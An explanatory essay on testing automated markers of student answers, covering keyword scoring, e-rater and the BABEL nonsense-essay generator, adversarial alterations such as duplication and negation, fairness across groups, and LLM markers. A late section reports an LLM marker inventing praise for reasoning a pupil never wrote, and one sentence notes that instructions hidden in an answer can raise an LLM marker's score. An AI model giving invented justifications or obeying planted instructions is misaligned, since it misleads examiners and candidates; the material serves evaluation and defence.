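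Much simpler software has also done well in this subject. In *Human vs. computer diagnosis of students' natural selection knowledge*, Nehm and Härtig (2012) wrote rules for a commercial text-analysis program to extract key concepts from more than 1,000 essays, and the results agreed substantially with expert scoring. Rules written for one question also worked on others, which suggests that students express these concepts in fairly regular ways. But the comparison concerned correct concepts, so the program could agree well with experts and still miss the cheetah student's mistake.

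### What students mean by "pressure"

Biologists often say that a "selective pressure", such as predation, favours some individuals over others. In *"Force-Talk" in Evolutionary Explanation*, Nehm, Rector and Ha (2010) studied what students mean by "pressure". The 266 biology majors typed explanations of how, for instance, a species of snail became poisonous or a species of rose lost its thorns. Whenever an answer contained "pressure" or "force", the system immediately prompted the student to explain the term and how it fitted into the explanation. Two researchers then scored the answers blind and settled their disagreements with a third.

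| Type of question | Answers | Used the terms accurately | Used the terms inaccurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a species gained a trait | 507 | 7.1% | 14.4% |
| How a species lost a trait | 492 | 3.3% | 9.1% |

Students used "pressure" inaccurately about two-thirds of the time in the first kind of question and nearly three-quarters of the time in the second. Some thought that pressure causes mutations, or that it creates a need to which the species responds. Several explained the term only by saying that it was biological. Their textbook used the idea on more than a dozen pages without defining it, and 12 of the course's 18 lectures mentioned it.

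In this class, a marker that gave a point for "selective pressure" would have given most of those points to answers that didn't deserve them. But evolution is hard, and students who avoid the word "pressure" may be wrong just as often. Comparing the accuracy of answers with and without the word would show whether it is a sign of misunderstanding or just uninformative.

Rector, Nehm and Pearl (2013), in *Learning the Language of Evolution*, extended the method to five words: "pressure", "select", "adapt", "need" and "must". They collected 1,282 explanations, most of them inaccurate, and 81% of the students used at least one of the words. The students' follow-up explanations usually didn't change how the researchers interpreted the original answers. When they did, they mostly cleared up an ambiguity and seldom changed whether an answer was judged right or wrong. So an expert who reads the whole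 answer can often tell what the student means, even though the word alone is not enough. This is encouraging for any marker, human or machine, that takes account of the surrounding sentence.

Students who used "pressure" and "adapt" appropriately also tended to do better in biology, but did not differ significantly in reading and writing ability. This resembles Marker A's pattern, at least for words used appropriately.

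### Marking the links between ideas

Even an accurate count of the concepts in an answer can miss whether the student has connected them. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of the concept-matching program c-rater on four questions whose mark schemes reward connections. One question asked American middle-school pupils whether a metal, wooden or plastic spoon would feel hottest after 15 seconds in hot water, and why. Its mark scheme had four levels, not counting those for blank and off-task answers.

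| Level | What the pupil does | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Gives invalid ideas | Metal traps heat best and stays hot longer |
| Partial link | Gives valid ideas without connecting them | Metal heats up a lot in a short time |
| Full link | Makes one valid connection | Metal transfers heat faster than plastic or wood |
| Complex link | Makes two or more valid connections | The spoons are equally hot, but metal feels hottest because it conducts better |

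All four examples are about hot metal, so a list of basic terms would not separate them. To use c-rater, the team had to turn the scheme into a list of concepts and rules for combining them. The first lists had 12 to 18 concepts per question, and human raters who used them agreed poorly with one another. The team cut the lists to 6 to 10 concepts. It also merged the top two levels because few pupils had reached the highest.

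The resulting scores were barely correlated with the number of words, with correlations between .07 and .14 for c-rater and between .09 and .16 for the human raters. This is good discriminant evidence, though on two of the questions the human scores averaged only about 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 4. When most pupils score near the bottom, there is little variation for length to predict.

The convergent evidence is weaker. c-rater's scores correlated at .67 to .72 with the original human scores, which were given under the scheme that rewards links, so the two sets of scores shared about half of their variation. On two questions, c-rater's agreement with humans who used the new lists was well below the agreement between humans, and Liu and colleagues concluded that c-rater could not replace human raters.

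Some of c-rater's errors looked like those of a keyword list, despite its grammatical analysis. On a question about carbon dioxide, the program had trouble distinguishing the correct idea that the gas warms the climate from the mistaken idea that the gas is itself warm. Both involve "carbon dioxide" and "warm". One pupil, explaining how animals depend on the sun, wrote that some of them "bite the plant" to obtain glucose. Nobody had listed "bite" as a synonym for "eat", so c-rater failed to detect the idea.

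Later systems learned to predict such scores from marked answers. In *Automated scoring of science explanations for multiple NGSS dimensions and knowledge integration*, Riordan, Wiley and colleagues used a similar scheme with pupils at 11 schools. On four questions, including one about how a rabbit gets energy from the sun, the system's scores for linking ideas agreed with human scores with a QWK of .65 to .79.

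An automated marker may not detect links between ideas, even if the marking scheme rewards them. This system's inputs were words, pairs of neighbouring words, short strings of letters and small grammatical fragments joining three words. None of them could represent a connection between photosynthesis in one sentence and the rabbit's energy four sentences later. But pupils who make that connection probably also mention glucose and chloroplasts, and the system could use those words to predict a high score.

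The human raters and the system both gave each answer separate scores for the ideas it contained and for the links between them. A fairly easy check is to compare how strongly the two scores correlate for the raters and for the system. If the correlation were .60 for the raters and .90 for the system, the system would be failing to separate things that people can separate. Riordan and colleagues report how well each machine score matched its human counterpart, which doesn't show whether this is happening.

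### Whether technical terms are part of understanding

Liu and colleagues describe pupils at the top level as connecting ideas and using "proper scientific language". Whether it is fair to count the language depends on whether using a subject's terms well is part of understanding it.

There is a good case that knowing technical terms is part of understanding a subject. One of the questions asks whether heat energy and temperature are the same, which students can't answer without knowing how scientists use the two words. Technical terms also preserve distinctions that everyday language blurs. A student who uses "force", "energy" and "power" interchangeably may be able to picture a falling hailstone but will soon get lost in a calculation. People who work in a subject also need to follow what others write, and a nurse who understands an infection but can't name it on a chart will have trouble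 telling colleagues about it. This view also fits the finding that students who use "pressure" and "adapt" aptly tend to get better biology results.

However, Nehm and colleagues point out that "pressure" isn't a necessary part of an evolutionary explanation. A student can say that birds ate the snails that weren't poisonous, so the poisonous ones left more young, without leaving out anything important. People also show understanding by using an idea, such as by predicting the forces on the lift, and they can do that in plain words. Even the link with biology results is ambiguous, because the people who mark biology courses may also reward the terms.

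The case for requiring a particular term is strongest when the question is about that term or when candidates will need it for later study or work. The case is weak when a question asks for an explanation and doesn't mention terminology. Examiners can avoid much of the difficulty by awarding a separate mark for the term and telling candidates about it.

The decision changes which marks count as errors. If the hailstone question carries one mark, for example, the scheme could accept the physics in any words, or it could also require the term "resultant force".

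| Answer | Physics in any words | Physics and the correct term |
|---|---|---|
| "The air pushes up exactly as hard as gravity pulls down" | Refusing the mark is false denial | Giving the mark is false credit |
| "The resultant pressure is zero", from a student who means force | Refusing the mark is arguably false denial | Giving the mark is false credit |
| "The resultant force is zero", from a student who can't say what that means | Giving the mark is false credit | Giving the mark is false credit |

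A student who has only memorised the term doesn't get the mark under the stricter scheme, because that scheme also requires the physics. Requiring the term only means that students who understand the physics can lose the mark for not using it. The importance of technical language can therefore justify rejecting plain wording, but not giving credit to answers that use the term without explaining the physics.

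How to read the correlations also depends on what the marks are supposed to measure. If they are supposed to measure understanding however it is worded, Marker B's .70 correlation with a vocabulary test is strong evidence against their validity. If vocabulary is part of what they measure, some of that correlation is legitimate, but the weak correlation with the interview is still a problem.

### Who loses marks for unexpected wording

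False denials are probably more common for some groups of candidates than for others. A candidate writing in a second language may understand why the hailstone falls at a constant speed but not know the word "resultant" or even "balanced", and a candidate who speaks a dialect may phrase a correct answer in a way that is rare in the training answers.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of candidates. Suppose that 1,000 candidates understand the hailstone question and that 100 of them are writing in a second language. If a marker denies credit to 20 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, its overall rate of false denial is 6.5%, but the rate is 20% for the second-language writers and 5% for the rest.

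Human markers can be biased too. In *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations*, Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which people marking state writing exams failed essays with features of African American English more often than essays of the same quality with other non-standard features. They also cite a 2024 study in which automated and human markers agreed closely, and both were more lenient towards pupils who were not English learners.

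Kim and colleagues tested their own program, PyrEval, which looks for six main ideas in essays about roller coasters. They compared its judgements with manual ones on essays by 307 American eighth-graders and found that it did not penalise non-standard grammar, such as writing that the cart "go down" the hill. Pupils' essays also improved after the program's feedback, whether or not they contained such grammar. *Measuring evolution learning* lists a similar result from Ha and Nehm (2016), who found that spelling errors by English learners did not bias EvoGrader, an automated marker of evolution answers.

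These results are reassuring about grammar and spelling, which a program can be built to ignore, but they provide less evidence about vocabulary. A pupil who writes "moving energy" because "kinetic" is unfamiliar presents a harder problem than one who drops the "s" from "goes", and that problem matters most for keyword marking.

To test whether automated marking is fair, researchers often check whether the gap between machine and human marks differs between groups of students. Comparing the groups' average marks isn't enough, because one group may have had worse teaching and understand less. *Validation of automated scoring of science assessments* (2016) reports satisfactory agreement between machine and human scores on eight science questions, both overall and for subgroups. But Tes, a British education magazine, cites research by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm appeared to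 treat racial and ethnic groups differently. Even equal agreement in every group only shows that the machine is about as fair as the human markers.

A better check is to compare candidates who received the same mark on an outside measure, such as an interview. If those writing in a second language consistently do better in the interview than the others, perhaps when it is held in their first language, the marks understate what they know. Employers use the same idea to look for predictive bias. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a paper on a spoken test used in hiring, reports that computer scores showed group differences similar to those in human scores and no predictive bias. An exam board could use later course results as the outside measure, though these can have the same language bias as the exam.

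### Evidence on large language models

LLMs should recognise "moving energy" more easily than older programs did, but they may respond to other features of language. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), from a project involving several British universities, compared the official marks for 761 psychology essays by 125 undergraduates with the marks that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave them. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider range of words, had more complex sentences or did more to signal connections between ideas. The official marks had almost no relationship with any of these features.

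Discriminant evidence is meant to catch this pattern. The effects were small, however, and range of vocabulary was the strongest predictor of the models' combined mark. The headline of the University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, refers to "rewarding 'style over substance'", which is a stronger claim than small correlations can support.

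Inconsistent human marking may account for part of the contrast. If only half of the variation in human marks reflects real differences between essays, a true correlation of .20 with vocabulary would shrink to .20 × √.5, or about .14, which is noticeably weaker but still not zero. The three models also agreed with one another much better than they agreed with the human markers. They may all give higher marks to elaborate prose, or they may apply the criteria more consistently than busy lecturers do. OpRaise treats the human marks as correct, so its results can't distinguish these explanations. Interviewing some of the 125 students about their essays might have done so.

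Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon give a more favourable account in *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), though they have a commercial interest in the answer. They work for No More Marking, which sells schools a system in which AI and human judges compare two pieces of writing and choose the better one. A statistical model turns many such choices into scores. They report that the AI judges agree with human judges almost as often as humans agree with one another. They also present two kinds of evidence beyond agreement. Pupils' scores correlate from one session to the next about as strongly with AI judges as with human ones. In Australian schools, the AI scores also rose with age as earlier research would predict, quickly at first and then more slowly.

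We would expect both results if the AI judges measure writing quality, but a word count might produce them too. Older children write more, and a child who writes a lot in autumn will probably write a lot in spring. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves give essay length as an example of something an AI could measure very consistently without measuring quality, so it would be natural to report how closely their scores correlate with length.

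The best evidence that AI judges have an advantage over human ones concerns handwriting. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that all the large disagreements between AI and human judges had so far turned out to be human errors, mostly caused by bad handwriting. If so, the AI judges avoid a source of construct-irrelevant variance that has troubled examiners for decades. But Christodoulou reviews these disagreements for the company, and the finding would be more convincing if the reviewers came from outside it and didn't know which judge had preferred which piece.

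Christodoulou and Wheadon say they still need to compare the AI scores with external tests of reading and mathematics. If the judges are measuring writing, the scores should correlate more strongly with reading than with mathematics, even among pupils who write a similar amount.

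## Altering answers to see what moves the score

Children who write well also tend to write more, so a correlation can't easily show whether a marker is rewarding the quality of the writing or its length. Altering an answer can separate the two. If someone pastes a second copy of an essay below the first and the score goes up, the marker has rewarded length, because the copy adds nothing else.

Altering answers works just as well for testing how a marker handles vocabulary. Willms and Pado (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, want a short-answer marker to respond to content "beyond keyword spotting" and to ignore trivial changes. A tester can check whether the marker responds to content by changing an answer's meaning while keeping its words, and whether it ignores trivial changes by rewording the answer without altering its meaning.

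### Building the test

The tester starts with real answers that the marker has already scored, changes one thing in each and has them marked again. Before seeing the new scores, the tester should ideally predict what a valid marker would do. The predictions below are for one-mark questions about the hailstone and why slowly cooled rocks have large crystals.

| Change | Example | What a valid marker should do |
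|---|---|---|
| Add a negation | "The forces on the hailstone are not balanced" | Withdraw the mark |
| Reverse the cause | "Large crystals make magma cool slowly" | Withdraw the mark |
| Paraphrase | "Gravity and air resistance cancel out" | Keep the mark |
| Repeat a wrong answer | "Gravity is stronger. Gravity is stronger." | Still give no mark |
| Add related filler to a wrong answer | "Gravity is stronger. Hail forms in thunderclouds." | Still give no mark |
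| Cut the answer to a list of terms | "balanced, forces, hailstone" | Withdraw the mark |
| Swap in an answer to another question | "The magma cooled slowly", for the hailstone | Give no mark |

Repetition and filler need wrong answers to start from, because a correct one-mark answer has no higher mark to reach.

Comparing different kinds of filler can also help explain why a score rises. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) describes tests that add Wikipedia sentences related to the question, and others that add irrelevant material. If only the related sentences raise the score, the marker is probably giving marks for topic vocabulary. If both kinds raise it, length is the more likely explanation.

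The predictions depend on what the question measures. A bare term deserves the mark when the question asks only for a term, as with the pupils who had to name melting. Spelling mistakes should lower the score in a test of written English but not in a test of physics.

Someone who knows the subject also has to read the altered answers, because the alteration may not have done what the tester intended. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used software to swap words for synonyms in pupils' science answers. This reduced an LLM's agreement with the official labels more than any of their other changes. But the software had turned one pupil's "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off", which the LLM was right to reject, and another swap produced the phrase "none others them same materials". When Deng and colleagues paraphrased answers instead, agreement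 hardly changed, so some of the drop probably came from bad synonyms rather than from a weakness with unexpected wording.

Reversing cause and effect needs similar care. "The magma cooled slowly because the crystals are large" seems to have the cause backwards, but a geologist could write it to mean that the large crystals are evidence of slow cooling.

### Measuring the change with Cohen's d

On a one-mark question, the tester can count how many of the answers that earned the mark still earn it after someone inserts "not". If 150 out of 200 do, the marker misses the negation three times out of four.

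For scores on a longer scale, researchers often report Cohen's d, which divides the average change by the spread of the scores:

d = (mean after − mean before) / √((SD before² + SD after²) / 2)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean. A d of 0 means scores didn't change on average, and a negative d means they fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

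Walsh and Ivan, whose figures fit this formula, used it to test their GPT-5 system for marking personal and professional skills. The original responses averaged 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.17. When they added a stock sentence to every response, the average rose to 3.28 and the standard deviation fell to 1.02. The change of 0.17, divided by a spread of 1.10, gives a d of about 0.15. (Walsh and Ivan report 0.16, presumably from unrounded figures.)

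This effect size is "paired" because each altered answer is compared with its original. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes instead, which can give a very different number. Suppose doubling the length of essays raises their scores by 0.9 on average, and the standard deviation is 0.3 for these rises and 1.2 for the scores themselves. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives a d of 0.75, while dividing by that of the rises gives 3, so it's worth checking which method a paper used before comparing its result with another paper's.

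An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If an alteration raises half of the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, d is 0 even though every score changed. The tester should therefore report how many scores rose and how many fell.

The choice of answers also matters, because a score already at the bottom of the scale can't fall and one at the top can't rise. Walsh and Ivan divided the scale into ten bands and took up to two responses from each band for each of their 30 questions, which gave them 545 responses. Their simulations had suggested that 500 would be enough to estimate d with a 95% confidence interval less than 0.2 wide.

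If an LLM does the marking, the tester should also rescore the unaltered answers, because the scores may vary even when the text is unchanged. When Walsh and Ivan introduced random errors into 10% of the characters, the average score rose slightly (d = 0.09, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.18). The typing errors are unlikely to have improved the responses, so effects of about that size in their other experiments may not mean much either.

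### Experts try to fool e-rater

ETS published an early challenge to its own essay engine, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software wrote essays intended to score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers also scored the essays.

*Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a position statement from NCTE, an association of American English teachers, summarises the results. The human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, while e-rater came within a point of the readers on only 65%. Its scores were more often too high than too low. Some essays got the top score of 6 from e-rater but very low scores from people. These essays repeated whole paragraphs, or used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with a statement they were supposed to analyse. Essays with subtle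 transitions or frequent literary allusions got lower scores from e-rater than they deserved.

The 65% figure does not show how e-rater scored ordinary essays, because these writers were trying to get wrong scores from it. They could also change length, vocabulary and structure at once, so it is often hard to say which change caused a wrong score. Unlike many later tests, though, this one had a human score for every altered essay.

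Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not score essays accurately if it were the only marker in a high-stakes test. A later summary, *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), reports that newer versions of the engine flag this kind of repetition, so the essays go to human raters without an e-rater score.

### Perelman's generator of meaningless essays

Supporters of essay engines responded to such results by saying that experts could fool a machine but students couldn't. Perelman recalls in *BABEL Generator* that he decided to test this claim with another computer, which was less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which turns up to three keywords into a nonsense essay.

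The team designed the BABEL Generator around features e-rater was known to count, such as long, rare words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that the work took four weeks of weekly meetings and that the generator's essays got high scores from all four engines the team could access. One essay that got a 6 from e-rater contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

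Perelman compares the features that scoring engines count to a wall of books. The owner is probably well read, but an interior decorator may have bought the books for show.

The team reached e-rater through a paid practice website for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test for postgraduate study. Perelman's page lists the scores and lengths of 38 essays:

| Score out of 6 | Number of essays | Length in words |
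|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 896–998 |
| 5 | 18 | 558–998 |
| 4 | 4 | 481–536 |

No essay scored below 4. The four shortest got the four lowest scores, and no essay under 890 words got a 6. Since all the essays were equally meaningless, this is good evidence that length raised e-rater's scores. However, the team made the longer essays by mixing paragraphs from two outputs, which might have changed more than the word count. The website rejected one further essay, of 1,071 words, as too long.

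### The test makers' reply

On the practice website e-rater worked alone, but in the real GRE a person read each essay too. ETS has presented this pairing as a suitable compromise that reduces the cost of human reading while keeping people in the process. Under the GRE rule that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores if they agreed closely. If they didn't, a second person read the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores.

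Under that rule, the first reader would have given a BABEL essay a very low score, the gap would have sent it to a second reader, and e-rater's score would have been dropped, so the essay would have gained nothing from it. The safeguard is much weaker against a small advantage. Suppose that padding gets a weak but sincere essay a 4 from the engine, the reader gives it a 3, and the rules count a one-point gap as close agreement. The final score is 3.5, so the padding has added half a point.

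*Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes another way ETS has used e-rater, a "check score model" that compares the engine's score with the human one. If the engine's score is used only to call in another reader and never enters the average, padding that raises the engine's score doesn't directly raise the final score.

Neither arrangement helps when no person reads the essay, so filters matter most in tests with the fewest human readers. In the Texas school tests, people see only some of the answers, and a strange answer reaches them only if it triggers one of the engine's flags or is picked for human scoring in some other way.

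### A detector for BABEL essays

ETS researchers then built a filter to detect BABEL essays, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They used BABEL to generate 106,239 essays for 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores, with many more 3s on some tasks, but Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that its scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

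BABEL's nonsense essays scored well because they have no spelling mistakes, many linking phrases and many rare words, each of which raises e-rater's weighted sum. The sum includes no measure of whether a real candidate would write that way.

The detector used the same features differently. It learned from 165,070 essays, about half of them real, which combinations of feature values were typical of BABEL. It then classified another 41,260 essays without error. The task was relatively easy because one program had written all the fakes, and their vocabulary was so strange that the measure of rare words alone separated them almost completely from the real essays.

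A filter also has to avoid flagging honest candidates. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 real essays. Their abstract reports that it flagged 76, but their results table adds up to 90, of which 76 came from one task in an English-language test. Human readers had given one of the 90 a score of 2, and had either scored the others 1 or less or judged them impossible to score.

Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", since no student could run BABEL in an exam room. He argued that a student could memorise rare words and learn to pad sentences, and that the detector would almost certainly miss the result. He also noted that the newer engine still gave moderate to high scores to gibberish, including almost nothing but 5s on one task. If a filter removes the worst examples but the scoring stays the same, the engine still can't distinguish sense from nonsense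 in the remaining essays.

Cahill and colleagues agree that a student is unlikely to write a BABEL essay in a test, so the disagreement is about milder tricks. They cite a 2014 experiment in which ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

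He is right that this is a small proportion, but the proportion in his own essays was close to 100%. A useful test would try proportions in between, replacing 10%, 20% and 40% of the words in the same real essays with pretentious ones, and have both people and the engine score each version. If the engine's scores rose while the human scores fell, we would know roughly how much pretentious vocabulary a candidate needs to raise the engine's score.

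Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely all the content words in an essay are related in meaning. "Snow" and "holidays", for example, are more closely related than "gravity" and "remuneration". On average, BABEL essays scored lower than real ones on this measure for all five tasks. On four tasks, only the least cohesive real essays scored as low as the most cohesive BABEL ones. On the fifth, where candidates summarise and compare two sources, the scores overlapped considerably, so a strict cut-off would have flagged many honest candidates.

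### Nonsense in short answers

Simple changes to an answer can affect the scores that short-answer markers give, even though these systems look for content and might seem harder to fool than essay engines. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Higgins and Heilman tested three of the best short-answer systems from a public competition. The researchers varied the length of answers, reused words from the question and added general academic vocabulary. Some of these strategies had significant effects, but the systems differed greatly, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could predict how vulnerable a system was from its design alone.

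Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, created 25,000 bad answers to ten questions from American schools. Some were random letters or random words. Others were correct answers with the words in random order. A third kind listed nouns that real students had used. For a question about how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons, one such list was "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python" (the software had mislabelled "eat" as a noun).

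The team tried the fake answers on two markers that had learned from human marks. One used short strings of letters and words, along with the length of the answer, and the other was a neural network. A perfect marker would have given every fake answer zero.

| Marker | Agreement with human marks on real answers (QWK) | Fake answers given zero |
|---|---|---|
| Letter and word strings | .67 | about 77% |
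| Neural network | .77 | 53% |

The marker that agreed better with people on real answers was much easier to fool. Up to 60% of the shuffled answers got at least partial credit, and fake answers scored higher when they used words or letter patterns from real answers to the same question. This comes close to showing directly that a marker can give undeserved credit for the right vocabulary.

On one chemistry question, the system based on letter strings accepted more than 90% of the answers made of random letters. The string in the paper's title got full marks, apparently because it contains "ns", "nv" and "kg", which occur in good chemistry answers, in words like "constant" and in the abbreviation for kilograms. The system used such fragments so that it could recognise misspelt words like "bambboo", which shares most of its fragments with "bamboo".

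Removing the fragments and single words from the system made it reject most of the nonsense, but it then agreed less well with human marks on real answers. Training it on shuffled answers labelled as wrong was a better compromise, though it still accepted some fakes. A filter that counted words missing from a dictionary worked well against random letters, but flagged about 3.6% of real answers. Another filter, which checked for words absent from the training answers, rejected more than half of the real ones. Any of these defences could harm candidates who misspell words or phrase things unusually.

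These tests don't measure how often candidates submit such answers. Ding and colleagues chose their own mixture of fakes, so the 53% is not an error rate for any exam. Suppose 100,000 people answer the hailstone question. Ten of them type the right words in a random order, and the marker credits 6 of those answers. Another 2,000 sincerely write that the forces are not balanced, and the marker credits 5% of them. The first weakness looks far worse in an altered-answer test, with a failure rate of 60%, but it produces only 6 wrong marks, compared with 100 from the second. To estimate how many marks are wrong in a real exam, someone has to count how often each kind of answer appears among real scripts, as Cahill and colleagues did for BABEL-like essays.

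### A fine-tuned model that rewards repetition

Ravindran and Choi, both of ETS, repeated the old duplication trick on a newer kind of marker. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), they fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on 15,528 American school essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. It agreed with human scores on 10,356 other essays with a very high QWK of .87. Ravindran and Choi then altered those other essays in seven ways.

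| Change | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Repeat the essay once | +0.93 |
| Repeat the essay twice | +1.28 |
| Add ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
| Add ten words typical of low-scoring essays | −0.13 |
| Add three sentences of impressive-sounding filler | −0.05 |
| Put the paragraphs in a random order | −0.06 |
| Put the words in a random order | −2.10 |

Nearly 80% of the essays gained at least a point when their text appeared twice. Essays that people had rated 3 or 4 gained about a point on average, while those rated 6 gained only 0.27 because they had little room to rise.

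Adding words that are more common in good essays, such as "dependence" and "platforms", to the end of an essay lowered the score very slightly. Scrambling all the words lowered it by two points, so the model wasn't just counting which words appeared. That is a clear improvement on a keyword list, but the added words were general vocabulary and not the key terms of a particular question, so a history or biology marker would need its own test.

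The order of the paragraphs made almost no difference to the score, even though it usually matters to an argument. Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe had already found, in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, that neural essay markers were poor at handling grammatical sentences in an incoherent order. They built a separate model of how well neighbouring sentences connect and trained it together with the scoring model, which helped to flag such essays.

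The duplication result suggests that the model learned to treat length as a sign of quality. A simple program can detect repeated text, and e-rater has had a flag for it for years, but a repetition filter won't catch padding in fresh words. The test with impressive-sounding filler doesn't settle whether length raised the score, because the filler was only 26 words long, while duplication added a whole essay. A fairer comparison would add several hundred words of new but empty prose.

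### An LLM-based system that penalises repetition

Walsh and Ivan got the opposite result from duplication. The responses were short, with an average of 54 words.

| Change | Average score (1 to 5) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Repeat the response | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 | 0.16 |
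| Swap in an answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Swap in an answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Adding a summary of the scenario made responses 77% longer without changing the average score, which is strong evidence that this system doesn't reward length. Repetition lowered the score slightly. Walsh and Ivan think this reflects the importance of clear, precise responses. But if the test is meant to measure teamwork and not writing, repetition shouldn't lower the score, though test-takers can't exploit this fault.

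The two studies differ in the type of model, the length of the responses and the skill being measured. Any of these could explain the contrast, so it does not show that LLMs have solved the problem that Ravindran and Choi found. Walsh and Ivan's system can reward length only if one of the features its LLM identifies reflects length, while a model trained directly on essay scores can learn to reward it without anyone noticing.

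The stock sentence is the closest thing here to a memorised keyword, and it raised the average by less than a fifth of a point. Some of that gain may be deserved, because promising to be respectful is some evidence of how a person would behave. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence and say that others need testing, alone and in combination. A candidate who memorised five might gain more, or the sentences after the first might add little.

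The large negative numbers make the off-topic results look more reassuring than they are. Responses that showed the right skill but described the wrong situation still averaged 2.38, and only 13% of them got the minimum score, compared with 35% when the skill was also wrong. Someone who prepared a good all-purpose answer about collaboration could therefore expect some credit without engaging with the scenario. Whether that is false credit depends on how a human rater would score the same response, and Walsh and Ivan don't report human scores for the altered versions.

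Walsh and Ivan also tested whether the quality of the writing affected the scores, which it is not supposed to do. Random errors in up to 30% of characters had little effect, although a sentence with that many errors is barely legible. At 40% the scores fell sharply (d = −0.70). In another experiment, an LLM rewrote the responses at different reading levels while trying to keep the meaning. The simplest versions averaged 2.89 and the most complex 3.22. They describe writing sophistication as generally ignored, which is fair for modest differences, but scores rose slightly as the language became more elaborate. The simplest versions were also the shortest, so they may have lost some content.

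Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test. That doesn't make the results wrong, and they published an unflattering one about stock phrases. But outsiders often can't repeat such work. Perelman says that ETS would let him use e-rater again only if it could review his publications and remove references to the company.

### Constant answers and invented reasoning

Deng and colleagues, whose synonym software produced the faulty alarm, also replaced every pupil's answer with the same short text. They tested Qwen 2.5, an openly available LLM now well behind the best models, on questions from the same collection of school science answers that Zhao and Li used. The model rejected this text more than 90% of the time.

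When every pupil's answer was the single word "solution", the model still marked 4.6% of them correct and another 5% partly correct. For a question about the masses of the liquids in two cups, it generated feedback praising the pupil for correctly explaining that the masses would be the same because the solutions had the same concentration. The pupil's supposed answer contained no such explanation, so the model had apparently taken it from the reference answer.

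This is a different fault from keyword matching, but it can have the same result. A keyword list credits "solution" because the word is on the list, whereas the LLM credited it because the word fitted the topic and the model supplied the rest of the explanation. A real pupil who writes a vague but relevant phrase might benefit in the same way, and the written justification would make the mark look well founded. Giving the model a reference answer may encourage this, which a tester could check by running the constant answers with and without the reference answer.

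Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) found that instructions hidden in an answer can also raise the score an LLM marker gives it, a weakness that keyword lists don't have.

Ravindran and Choi, Walsh and Ivan, and Deng and colleagues repeated, padded, misspelt and replaced answers in their experiments on language models, but none of them reports the most obvious test of keyword matching, which is to insert "not" into correct answers. The low scores that LLMs gave to real contradictory answers in the study by Zhao and Li suggest that most current models would also give low scores to answers altered this way. An exam board could test its own automated marker in an afternoon on 200 such answers, once a teacher had confirmed that all of them were now wrong.

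## Watching how candidates and teachers adapt

In a laboratory test, the tester chooses how to alter the answers. Once candidates know or guess what an automated marker gives marks for, they change how they write their answers, and an accuracy figure based on last year's answers may no longer hold.

The keyword marker agreed with a perfect marker on 93% of 1,000 answers. Suppose candidates then learn that the expected terms are enough to earn the mark. The next 1,000 candidates understand the subject as well as the first 1,000 did, but 160 more of those who don't understand it include the terms.

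| | Uses the terms | Does not use the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shows understanding | 600 | 30 |
| Does not show understanding | 200 | 170 |

The keyword marker now gives the mark to 800 candidates and agrees with the perfect marker on 770 answers, or 77%. The agreement expected by chance is

P(e) = 0.80 × 0.63 + 0.20 × 0.37 = 0.578

so kappa is (0.77 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578), or about 0.455, down from 0.85 and far below the usual threshold of .70. The share of credited answers that lack understanding rises from 6% (40 of 640) to 25% (200 of 800), although nobody has touched the software. If every candidate learned to include the terms, the marker would give everybody the mark and its kappa would be 0.

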